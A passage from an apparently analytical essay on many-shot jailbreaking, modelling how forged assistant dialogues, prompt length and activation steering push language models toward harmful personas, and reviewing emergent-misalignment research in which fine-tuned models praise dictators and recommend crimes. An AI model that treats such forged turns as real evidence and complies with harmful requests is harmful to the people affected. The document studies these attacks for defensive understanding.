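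The internal intervention is called activation steering. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Bigelow and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations for answers that fit a persona and those for answers that do not. They then multiplied this difference by m and added it to the activations in one layer while the model ran. If the model represents the persona as a direction in its activations, this addition should shift the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. Changing the prior would have the same effect, so they describe steering as changing the prior and examples as supplying evidence.

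They tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions. Three sets concerned psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two concerned moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each set, they averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random prompts at each combination of 25 shot counts, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths. This gave 725 averages, to which they fitted four parameters.

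The probabilities followed S-shaped curves when plotted against N^(1−α), and steering moved the curves left or right, as the formula implies. Predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. The correlation was the same for a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. For the crossover point N*, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

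The high correlation is less impressive than it looks because the researchers held out only up to three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, and the fit still included every number of shots at the remaining strengths. This tests whether the formula can fill in a gap between two steering strengths, but not whether measurements at 16 shots can predict a model's behaviour at 128, which matters more for an attack that depends on length. A high correlation is also easier to get when many of the probabilities are near 0 or 1.

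The experiment does support the claim that the effects of steering and examples add up on the log-odds scale, at least for moderate steering. Steering that moves the log-odds by 2 with no examples also moves them by about 2 after thirty. This claim could have turned out false, but Bigelow and colleagues found the same pattern in several models. However, any formula that adds the two effects and passes the total through an S-shaped curve would predict this pattern, whether or not its terms are called "prior" and "evidence". The pattern also broke down under very strong steering, which pushed answers towards 50% even after long prompts, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

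The formula describes averages over many prompts, as Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge, so an individual prompt could behave quite differently. In these tests a single word reveals the persona, whereas a model that has adopted the harmful mode would still have to write a detailed answer to a dangerous request. The formula does not distinguish between adopting the mode and producing the answer.

### Counter-evidence and redundancy

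The models so far assume that every dialogue points the same way. Zhang and colleagues also allow for benign dialogues, in which the assistant behaves safely. These subtract from the log-odds, as tails do in the coin example. Suppose a prompt has k dialogues, a fraction r of them harmful, and that each harmful one adds α to the log-odds while each benign one subtracts β (this α is an amount of evidence, not an exponent). Then

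log-odds = L₀ + k [rα − (1 − r)β]

If r is below β/(α + β), the bracket is negative and a longer prompt makes the model safer.

Their results give a rough estimate of this break-even point. They tested seven multimodal models, which take images as well as text, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the image tests, a prompt with two harmful and six benign demonstrations produced harmful answers at a rate within two percentage points of the rate with no demonstrations, for every model. By the formula, the break-even fraction is then about a quarter, so one harmful demonstration offsets about three benign ones. The text tests were less consistent, and in tests that combined the two kinds of attack, the mixed prompts tended to produce somewhat fewer harmful answers than a prompt with no demonstrations.

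For each pair of harmful dialogues, i and j, Zhang and colleagues also subtract a redundancy term γᵢⱼ. The term is large if both dialogues concern the same kind of harm. This corrects the simple sum for overlapping evidence. The exact form of Bayes' rule would already account for the overlap, because it conditions each dialogue's probability on the earlier dialogues.

Spreading eight demonstrations over more categories of harm did make the attack more effective. In the text tests, GPT-5.4's rate of harmful answers rose from 26% with one category to 42% with eight. The rate also rose with the number of harmful demonstrations, from 11% with none to 47% with twelve when no benign ones were included. But the first four demonstrations raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 0.3 each, and the remaining eight by about 0.1 each. Again, it looks like each additional demonstration provides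 less evidence, which the formula with a constant α does not account for.

These tests don't isolate the effect of many-shot jailbreaking, because Zhang and colleagues also optimised the images and text, including the final request, to get past the models' safeguards. That helps explain why some models gave harmful answers to more than a third of requests with no demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues also used at most twelve demonstrations, so their results cover only the beginning of the curves that Anil and colleagues measured up to hundreds of demonstrations.

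They also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B. They recorded the model's internal states while it responded to different prompts, compressed these into fewer dimensions and fitted one to four bell-shaped clusters. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra clusters. Lower scores are better.

| Number of clusters | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,988 |
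| 2 | 96,813 |
| 3 | 100,323 |
| 4 | 104,936 |

Two clusters clearly fit best, as expected from the theory. But prompts full of harmful demonstrations differ from other prompts in topic and wording, and refusals differ from long answers. Either difference could produce two clusters even in a model that never weighs one mode against another. A more convincing test would keep the prompt and the style of answer fixed, then check whether a model's position between the clusters predicts its response to a new request.

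Zhang and colleagues ran a more demanding forecasting test than Bigelow and colleagues did. They fitted an S-shaped curve to results from some combinations of the number, harmful proportion, strength and variety of the demonstrations, then predicted the rate of harmful answers for combinations they had set aside. The predictions were off by about three percentage points on average. However, the fitted curve has a separate term for each factor, whereas the theory's formula multiplies the number of demonstrations by a term that depends on the harmful proportion. The test therefore showed that a simple S-shaped curve can predict the attack's success in new settings, but it did not test the exact formula they derived.

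They also spread the same demonstrations over several turns. If only the total evidence matters, this should make no difference. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate of harmful answers still rose with the number of demonstrations, but with eight demonstrations it was about 52% in the image tests, compared with 58% when all eight were in one turn. The gaps in the text and combined tests were similar in size, so placement may matter a little.

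### A general mode or a narrow task

None of these models specifies what the harmful mode covers. The model might infer that the assistant complies with any harmful request, or only that it complies with requests like those in the examples. The earlier finding that examples about discrimination did not carry over to a question about deception is hard to explain with just two modes.

Redundancy alone does not explain why examples on a single topic can fail. If eight dialogues on one topic carry little evidence because they repeat one another, this should hold whatever the final question is. But Anil and colleagues found that examples about deception alone worked well when the final question was also about deception.

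A third hypothesis accounts for more of the pattern. Suppose the assistant may be safe, may comply only with requests on one topic, or may comply with everything. The narrow hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the general one has a prior of 1 in 10,000. After enough compliant replies on that topic, the probability of the safe hypothesis is negligible. The other two predicted those replies equally well, so the narrow one is still ten times as likely as the general one. The model will almost certainly comply with another request on the topic, but it will comply with a request on a different topic only about 9% of the time, and more examples on the first topic won't change that.

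The effect is stronger if the model also considers which questions appear. If a generally harmful assistant would receive questions on four topics equally often, each further question on the same topic is four times as probable under the narrow hypothesis as under the general one. After five such examples, the narrow hypothesis is about 10,000 times as likely as the general one. A few compliant replies on other topics would reverse this, because the narrow hypothesis cannot account for them.

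This explains why varied examples transfer to a topic that none of them mentions. It also fits the replication on HarmBench, where examples from the same category as the request helped most when there were few of them. The narrow hypothesis starts with a higher prior, so it overtakes the safe one sooner. But anyone can add a hypothesis after seeing the results, so a stricter test would fix the list of hypotheses first and predict how much each mixture of topics should transfer.

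In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Most research on this effect concerns fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, but *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) reported that narrow examples placed in a prompt can have a similar effect. If so, a model sometimes uses such examples to infer what the assistant is like in general, as well as what task to do.

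*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code may praise dictators and recommend crimes. If the same code is presented as material for a security course, the wider misbehaviour largely disappears. This is expected if the code is evidence about the character who wrote it. Insecure code from an assistant that was asked for working software suggests carelessness or malice, but in a security course it suggests neither.

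The same work provides evidence for a general mode. In its experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, four unrelated kinds of bad example shared a small set of directions in the model's activations, and these directions existed before fine-tuning. Removing them during training reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without this fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

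*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from four open models. Steering a single internal feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and it could also bring misaligned models close to their original behaviour. Fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. Perhaps an assistant's replies are better evidence about the assistant than an ordinary document with the same content, which would also help explain why invented dialogues work so well.

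In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against explaining emergent misalignment as a wholesale change of persona. They fine-tuned models from several families on bad advice or insecure code and tested them on 822 varied prompts. They used each model's activations from before fine-tuning to measure how close each prompt was to the training examples. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned models, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such relationship when they instead prompted a model to act as an evil persona.

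Li and colleagues also found that different kinds of training data can produce different internal changes. In one model, the directions associated with bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), while those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Reformatting the training data without changing its content cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average.

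These findings can be partly reconciled. A model may have a general harmful persona that training can strengthen, but express it mostly in situations that resemble the training examples. In many-shot jailbreaking, leaving the target topic out of the examples usually weakened the attack without stopping it, which also suggests something between one general mode and a separate habit for each topic. But fine-tuning and prompting may work differently inside the model. Li and colleagues' measure of distance could be applied directly to many-shot prompts to test for a general mode. If there is one, similarity between the examples and the final request should matter less as the examples become more varied.

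## Do language models really update like Bayesians?

The simple two-mode model predicts a curve that falls too slowly at first and then much too fast. The error may come from assuming only two modes, because Bayesian learners differ greatly in how fast they learn. One test is to ask which of them, if any, would produce the measured curve. Another kind of test doesn't use the curve, and checks whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other in the way Bayesian updating requires.

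### How fast Bayesians learn

The useful quantity is the excess NLL, the gap between the NLL after n shots and the value it approaches as n grows.

Take a Bayesian who chooses from a finite list of fixed hypotheses, such as the harmful and safe modes. With constant evidence e per shot and prior log-odds L₀, the excess NLL once the harmful mode is well ahead is about

(1 − p_s/p_h) × exp(−L₀ − ne)

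This decline is exponential. If e is 0.1, each further shot removes about 10% of the remaining excess. With more hypotheses, the rate depends on the alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the winning hypothesis, but the decline still eventually becomes exponential.

A Bayesian who estimates a quantity on a continuous scale learns more slowly, because some neighbouring values always fit the data almost as well. Suppose the task is to predict d noisy measurements, each with an unknown mean and a noise variance of 1. After n rounds, the estimate of each mean has an average squared error of about 1/n. An error of δ in a mean adds δ²/2 to the NLL, so the total excess is about d/(2n). Most standard statistical models with d parameters have about the same excess once n is large.

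The table compares the excess NLL of these two learners with a power law, using invented settings.

| Shots | Two fixed modes (prior 1 in 10,000, evidence 0.1 per shot) | Ten estimated parameters | Power law (C = 8, α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Between 100 and 1,000 shots, the excess nearly vanishes for the Bayesian with two modes and falls to a tenth of its value for the Bayesian estimating parameters. Under the power law, it falls only to about a third.

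The NLL of written answers to forbidden requests falls even more slowly. In a plot by Anil and colleagues, the values for all four categories lie roughly between 560 and 400 from 1 to 64 shots, so the exponent is at most about 0.1 if K is zero. On the personality questions, however, Claude 2.0's NLL appears to drop from around 10 to around 0.001 as the number of shots grows about a hundredfold, which is faster than 1/n. So the NLL falls more slowly than a textbook Bayesian's would on long answers, but not on one-word answers.

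It is also hard to be sure that the long answers follow a power law. If the NLL instead fell from 560 to 400 by the same amount with every doubling of the number of shots, the curve would stay within about 7 of a power law with the same endpoints.

### Can a Bayesian produce a power law?

One possible repair is to let later shots count for less because they overlap with earlier ones. The discount that Bigelow and colleagues use, under which the total evidence can grow as the square root of the number of shots, is too weak. With a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a threshold of 92 shots, it gives an NLL of less than a billionth at 1,000 shots, whereas the power law in the table gives 0.25. The NLL follows a true power law only if the total evidence grows as the logarithm of n, so that the nth shot adds α/n and the hundredth shot adds a hundredth as much evidence as the first. Overlap alone doesn't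 imply this rate. If the shots were close copies of one another, for instance, the total evidence would level off.

A different repair gives the Bayesian more hypotheses. Let the hidden variable be the rate at which the assistant complies with harmful requests, anywhere from 0 to 1. A common choice of prior, the beta distribution, acts as if the reasoner had already seen a compliant replies and b refusals. After n compliant replies in the prompt, the probability of another is

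(n + a) / (n + a + b)

With a = 1 and b = 100, this gives 8% at 8 shots, 39% at 64, 56% at 128 and 67% at 205. Claude 2.0's rates on requests about deception were 1%, 37%, 51% and 73% at the same shot counts. The match at the longer lengths is weak evidence, since b comes from fitting these same figures. The formula is also far too high at 8 shots. But it shows how much the choice of hypotheses matters. While n is small compared with b, the NLL falls by nearly the same amount each time the number of shots doubles. Once n is much larger than b, the NLL is about b/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

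Other priors give lower exponents. If the prior density shrinks like exp(−1/(1 − θ)) as the compliance rate θ approaches 1, so that near-total compliance is extremely improbable, the exponent is 0.5. A Bayesian learner's curve can therefore follow a power law, but a good fit is weak support for the theory if someone chose the prior after seeing the data.

### Averages over many questions

The measured curves are averages over many questions, and averaging can create a power law that no single question follows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for repeated attempts at a task. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But p differs between problems. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely,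 the average chance that k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1. The hardest problems produce this power law because they are the only ones still unsolved after many attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that −log of the average success rate falls as k^(−b) for large k if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. They then examined data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and from jailbreaks of several well-known chat models on 159 HarmBench prompts. The curves for individual problems and prompts were exponential, while most of the averages followed power laws. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attacks on it succeeded on every prompt within the allowed attempts, so no group of extremely hard prompts slowed the average down, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

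The theorem does not apply directly to shots. Its exponential decline follows from attempts being independent and having the same probability p, but adding a shot changes p. Anil and colleagues also averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues took the logarithm of an average.

The underlying argument still applies if each question follows the two-mode curve with its own evidence per shot, r. The number of shots, n, then matters only through the product rn. If the density of r near zero is proportional to r^(α−1), the average excess NLL is proportional to n^(−α) for large n. An exponent of 0.5 therefore requires many questions on which a compliant example provides almost no evidence.

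This would also explain why changing the prompt format moved the intercept but barely changed the exponent. A new format would have that effect if it multiplied every question's r by the same factor, and so would a change in the prior. Researchers would need to plot individual questions to test the idea. Each question's probability curve should be S-shaped with an exponential tail, and the power law should weaken in a set of questions with similar values of r.

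### Power laws without hypotheses

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues also propose a mechanism that involves no hypotheses. It relies on an attention head, a transformer component that gathers information from earlier tokens and weights each one. They suppose that early layers summarise each shot at its last token, one head averages these summaries, and later layers answer the final question from the average. Induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier, are a special case of this mechanism.

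The average of n randomly chosen summaries differs from its long-run value by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. In the expected success rate, deviations in opposite directions cancel except for a curvature effect proportional to 1/n, so the rate approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1.

The prompt's first token can produce the same law. If the head gives this token a weight w relative to each shot, the token's share of the total is w/(n + w), which also shrinks as 1/n for large n. Both mechanisms yield a power law without calculating a posterior, although Anil and colleagues did not test either one in a real model, and an exponent of 1 is much too high for the long answers.

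The dilution of the start token also follows the same arithmetic as a simple Bayesian estimate in which the prior counts as much as w examples. A network that only averages could therefore make the same predictions as a Bayesian. Finding a head that averages this way would show that the model does not need to represent hypotheses to behave like a Bayesian, but it would not refute the Bayesian description of the model's behaviour.

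So the power law counts against a Bayesian learner that has a short list of fixed hypotheses, gets equal evidence from every shot and follows the same curve for every question. It does not distinguish the other Bayesian learners described here from each other, or from a mechanism that merely averages. It can still be used to forecast the attack's success in longer prompts, because the forecast does not depend on what causes the power law.

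### Do a model's predictions fit together?

Some tests of Bayesian behaviour do not depend on a particular prior. In the coin example, a Bayesian who has seen ten heads in a row gives the next toss a 59.2% chance of heads. Another head would raise this to 61.7%, and a tail would lower it to 55.6%. The average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 59.2%, the same as the current prediction. A Bayesian cannot expect a prediction to rise or fall on average, because the current prediction already takes into account any reason to expect a change.

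This is the martingale property. For observations z₁ to zₙ and any k, it requires that

P(observation n + 1 is z | z₁…zₙ) = P(observation n + k is z | z₁…zₙ)

This equation holds for every Bayesian who treats the observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, anyone whose predictions are exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior.

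Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the property on models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave a model a series of observations, had it generate many possible continuations, and checked whether the generated values drifted. They also measured whether later changes were correlated with earlier values. They compared both statistics with the range in which a reference Bayesian model's results would fall 95% of the time.

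| Data | Observations given | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear departures for every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | Departures for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

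They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as the number of coin tosses grew. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They acknowledge that small errors accumulate when a model generates a long sequence. If the model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Accumulated errors could explain the failures with long runs of coin tosses, but they do not easily explain the clear failures with 50 numbers from a bell curve.

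A more basic objection is that the test assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data doesn't matter. A language model defines a single probability distribution over whole sequences, so its predictions are automatically consistent with the continuations it generates. If those continuations drift, the model is treating order as informative. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin might change over time would fail the same test, and this suspicion would be reasonable for a language model because order matters in much of the text used in pretraining. However, the formulas fitted to many-shot curves also assume that the order of the examples doesn't matter, so the results do count against a literal reading of those formulas.

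*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to enforce Bayesian behaviour by shuffling the examples and filtering out generated data that depart from it. This is sensible for getting reliable uncertainty estimates, but many-shot jailbreaking depends on how the model behaves without such corrections.

### Coin tosses supplied by someone else

In many-shot jailbreaking, the model reads evidence that somebody else has written. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested how small open models respond to such evidence, using coin tosses. With no examples, every model favoured heads. Telling a base model how biased the coin was hardly helped, and it generally still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Examples worked better, and three tosses brought Llama 3.1 8B's predictions noticeably closer to the true bias,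 although even 100 did not make them match it exactly.

The researchers then showed the models 100 tosses in which the chance of heads was 75% for the first half and 25% for the second. They compared the models' predictions with those of a Bayesian who keeps running counts of heads and tails and multiplies both counts by γ before adding each new toss. This is ordinary Bayesian updating if γ is 1, but older tosses count for less if γ is lower.

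The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 2 2B Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral 7B Instruct. It was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its chat version. With a γ of 0.47, a toss five places back counts for only about 2% as much as the latest one, and all the tosses together count for about as much as two new ones. That is more than a slight discount, which is how Gupta and colleagues describe it.

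Because the coin did change, a Bayesian who allowed for changes would also favour recent tosses. More seriously, the fitted discount cannot describe many-shot learning in general. In Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiments, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B kept shifting its answers over dozens of examples. If its memory were only about two examples long, its answers would have levelled off almost immediately. The same model therefore seems to weigh evidence differently depending on the task.

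The prompt's format may matter too. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a version of the coin task in which each toss arrives in a separate user message, followed by a stock acknowledgement under the assistant's label. Comparing this version with a plain list of the same tosses would help show whether results from coin experiments apply to prompts made of dialogues.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesians, since reordering the same examples changes their predictions. They measure how much this worsens prediction by the extra negative log-likelihood (NLL) a model incurs compared with a Bayesian predicting the same data. They prove that the average extra NLL from using one arbitrary order equals the extra NLL that would remain if the model averaged its predictions over all the acceptable orders,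 plus the reduction it forgoes by not averaging.

The models predicted simple sequences nearly as well as the Bayesian predictor. After 256 random symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss on the next symbol was 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's when there were two possible symbols and 0.039 bits higher when there were four. Both gaps were roughly half as large for the 14-billion-parameter version. (One bit is about 0.69 on the natural-logarithm scale.) These scores use predictions mixed with 1% uniform guessing.

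Giving heads a 58% chance when the right figure is 50% adds 0.020 bits of loss. By the d/(2n) rule, a Bayesian who has seen 256 tosses has only about 0.003 bits more loss than someone who knows the coin's true bias. The model's extra loss of 0.020 bits is about seven times that. Its predictions are therefore close to the Bayesian's in absolute terms, but it uses the evidence much less efficiently.

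Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a simpler rule that gives each symbol a probability equal to its frequency so far. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian predictions, especially after few observations, when the simpler rule gives zero probability to symbols that have not yet appeared. This is good evidence that the models combine data with something like a prior.

But these are averages over randomly generated data, and an attacker does not choose dialogues at random. A model could be close to Bayesian on nearly all ordinary sequences and far from it on a few unusual ones, and an attacker who can try many prompts needs to find only one of those.

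### Long prompts with nothing harmful in them

The Bayesian reading attributes the attack's success to the content of the examples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested whether prompt length has a separate effect. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text and counted how many of 50 clearly harmful requests received harmful answers. They mainly tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

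The number of harmful examples made little difference to the attack's success when the overall length stayed the same. Harmless questions and answers often worked as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Meaningless filler text could also work. As length increased, success typically peaked early, declined, and recovered near the maximum length.

Evidence accumulation alone cannot explain this. A safe assistant and a harmful one would both answer harmless questions, so such examples should barely change the log-odds, and meaningless text should have no effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models may instead develop a general tendency to respond, whatever the content.

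The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from these results. Most of the prompts began with an instruction that was itself a jailbreak attempt. When the instruction was harmless, the models mostly resisted, though harmful answers increased somewhat at the greatest lengths. The instruction may therefore have pushed the models towards harmful answers, while the long text weakened their resistance to it. The sample was also only 50 requests, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, although the researchers repeated each test with five different orderings.

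Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B behaved much more as the evidence account predicts, and harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones. After tuning, harmful examples were less effective than before, and harmless ones were more effective. Perhaps tuning taught the model to resist prompts that look like attacks but didn't teach it to keep refusing in long prompts generally.

Prompt length alone does not explain the results either. In Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiments, the answer that fits the persona is "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so the model could not work out which answer to give from the length of the prompt. The range of topics also affected the attack on Claude 2.0, although Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied topics. They suggest the difference may arise because they used existing public datasets, while the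 original researchers had a model write new examples.

Examples and prompt length most likely both have an effect. Examples move a model towards the behaviour they display, and long prompts can weaken the effect of safety training, which presumably relied mostly on shorter text. If so, a formula that attributes the whole curve to evidence will misestimate how much evidence each shot provides. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare harmful examples with harmless ones of the same length, leave out any jailbreaking instruction, and measure the NLL as well as the rate of harmful answers.

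### Behaving as if Bayesian

Most of these results are compatible with a weaker claim, that a model can behave *as if* it were Bayesian. This means that a formula with a prior and accumulating evidence predicts the model's answers reasonably well over some range of prompts. Such a fit doesn't show how the network calculates those answers. Gupta and colleagues make a claim of this kind, and state that they are not calling the models themselves Bayesian.

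The weaker claim is enough for some purposes. A developer who has fitted the formula to one model can estimate how many more examples an attacker would need if the prior were lower. The estimate could be badly wrong if the new prompts are much longer than the ones used for fitting or contain different kinds of text.

The experimental evidence is not enough to show that mathematical results about ideal Bayesians apply to language models. Those results assume that the reasoner applies Bayes' rule correctly to whatever evidence the adversary presents. The experiments measure average behaviour on prompts that the researchers sampled at random, and even on these the models weigh evidence inefficiently and respond to features, such as length, that should not count as evidence.

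## What the attacker changes: the prior, the posterior or the trust in the source

The dialogues in a many-shot prompt change the model's posterior. They cannot literally change its prior, because a prior is fixed before the evidence arrives. Saying that they manipulate the prior is loose but understandable, since each posterior is the starting point for the next piece of evidence. When the model reaches the attacker's real request, that starting point is far from the one its training gave it.

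### The effective prior

Write D for the invented dialogues and q for the final question. Bayes' rule gives

P(harmful | D, q) / P(safe | D, q) = [P(harmful | D) / P(safe | D)] × [P(q | D, harmful) / P(q | D, safe)]

The first ratio on the right comes from the posterior after the dialogues. We can call this posterior the effective prior, because it replaces the prior we would use if the question stood alone. The second ratio measures how much the question reveals about the mode. It equals 1 if people ask harmful and safe assistants the same questions, and then only the effective prior matters.

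In the two-mode example with evidence of 0.1 per shot, the harmful mode has a prior of 0.01% and an effective prior of 97% after 128 shots. A new conversation starts again at 0.01% because the weights have not changed. A developer who tests a model only with single questions measures the prior. Even if such tests turn up almost no harmful answers, they are weak evidence of how the model behaves at the end of a long prompt.

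The distinction also affects who gets hurt. A shift in the posterior lasts for one conversation, usually the attacker's, while a shift in the prior carries over to every conversation with the altered model, including those of people who don't know about the attack.

### Three powers an adversary may have

Suppose an attacker wants a reasoner to conclude that a fair coin is biased towards heads. He can toss it in full view and stop when heads are ahead. Every toss is real, but he has chosen how much evidence to produce. He can also give the reasoner a list of results that leaves out tails or includes heads he never tossed. This works only if the reasoner wrongly assumes that the list is a complete record of real tosses. Statisticians call this error misspecification, meaning that the reasoner's model of the data leaves out how the data arose. Finally, he can alter the reasoner itself before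 any toss, raising its initial probability that the coin is biased from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2.

| Power | With the coin | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evidence | Stopping when heads are ahead | Deciding which real conversations to show |
| Exploiting a wrong assumption about the source | Hiding tails or inventing heads | Writing replies that the assistant never gave |
| Altering the prior | Changing the figure of 1 in 100 | Changing the training data or the internal activations |

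Altering the prior requires access to the model's training or internals. Fine-tuning on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, would count as altering the prior. So would activation steering, according to Bigelow and colleagues' account of it. An attacker may also combine access to training with control of the prompt. Anil and colleagues mention earlier work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted through training that examples in the prompt can later activate.

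The sender of a many-shot prompt has no such access. He does choose the evidence, since he decides how many dialogues to include and which topics they cover, and he includes no refusals. But he would find few real conversations to use, because the model almost never complies without the attack. The dialogues are evidence of a harmful assistant only if the model treats them as a record of what an assistant really said, which would be a mistake about provenance, meaning who wrote each part of the prompt.

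### How much would doubt about the source help?

A Bayesian can allow for the possibility of forgery. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers and does not describe any measured model.

Suppose a reader gives a probability f to the hypothesis that somebody forged all the assistant's turns, and that this probability is the same whichever mode the assistant is in. Write P_h(D) and P_s(D) for the probabilities that a harmful and a safe assistant would really produce the turns D, and g(D) for the probability that a forger would write them. Then

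P(D | harmful) = (1 − f) P_h(D) + f g(D)

P(D | safe) = (1 − f) P_s(D) + f g(D)

Now let the forger be exactly as likely as the harmful mode to write these turns, so that g(D) = P_h(D). The first line reduces to P_h(D), and the likelihood ratio becomes

1 / [f + (1 − f) × P_s(D)/P_h(D)]

As compliant replies accumulate, P_s(D)/P_h(D) shrinks towards zero and the whole expression rises towards 1/f, which it can never exceed. If f is 0.1, the odds of the harmful mode rise at most tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, however long the prompt is. The table again assumes evidence of 0.1 per genuine shot.

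| Shots | Harmful mode, if the reader trusts every turn | Harmful mode, with f = 0.1 | Probability of forgery, with f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 32 | 0.2% | 0.07% | 73% |
| 64 | 5.7% | 0.10% | 98% |
| 128 | 97% | 0.10% | 99.9% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 0.10% | 99.9% |

The doubtful reader uses the same evidence as the trusting one, but starts out considering forgery a thousand times more probable than a harmful assistant. Both explain the compliant replies equally well, so almost all the probability lost by the hypothesis that the replies are genuine and come from the safe mode goes to forgery.

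This protection depends on treating the whole prompt as either genuine or forged. A reader who instead doubts each turn separately, with the same 10% chance of forgery, gets almost no benefit. Each shot then carries evidence of 0.090 instead of 0.1, the evidence still adds up across shots, and the two modes become equally likely after 103 shots instead of 92.

The cap also fails if the reader thinks a forger would be less likely than a harmful assistant to write such turns. For a long prompt the likelihood ratio approaches

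1 + (1 − f) P_h(D) / [f g(D)]

If a forger is one hundredth as likely as a harmful assistant to write the dialogues and f is still 0.1, the odds can rise about 900-fold, which takes the harmful mode from 0.01% to about 8%. The gap may also widen as the prompt grows. If each further dialogue is about 5% less probable from a forger than from a harmful assistant, the odds have no cap, and the harmful mode overtakes the safe one after about 140 shots. This happens when a reader expects forgeries to be clumsy and repetitive but an attacker uses another model to write fluent, varied ones.

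The error can also be in the opposite direction. Real users rarely ask an assistant hundreds of unrelated dangerous questions in a row, so a well-informed reader might think a forger ten times as likely as a harmful assistant to be behind such a prompt. The odds of the harmful mode would then increase by less than a factor of two. The reader's protection therefore depends partly on a general willingness to suspect forgery and partly on a good idea of what forgeries look like.

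*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a related problem in economics. A firm reads a central bank's report before deciding how much to invest. With some probability, a leader dictates the report, and the firm cannot tell whether this has happened. The leader chooses the message with the firm's reaction in mind, whereas the forger in the calculation above writes according to fixed probabilities.

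### Senders whose motives the reader knows

Economists have studied how far one party can steer another by controlling the evidence they see. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both errors equally bad. The prosecutor and the judge both think the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must by law report the full outcome.

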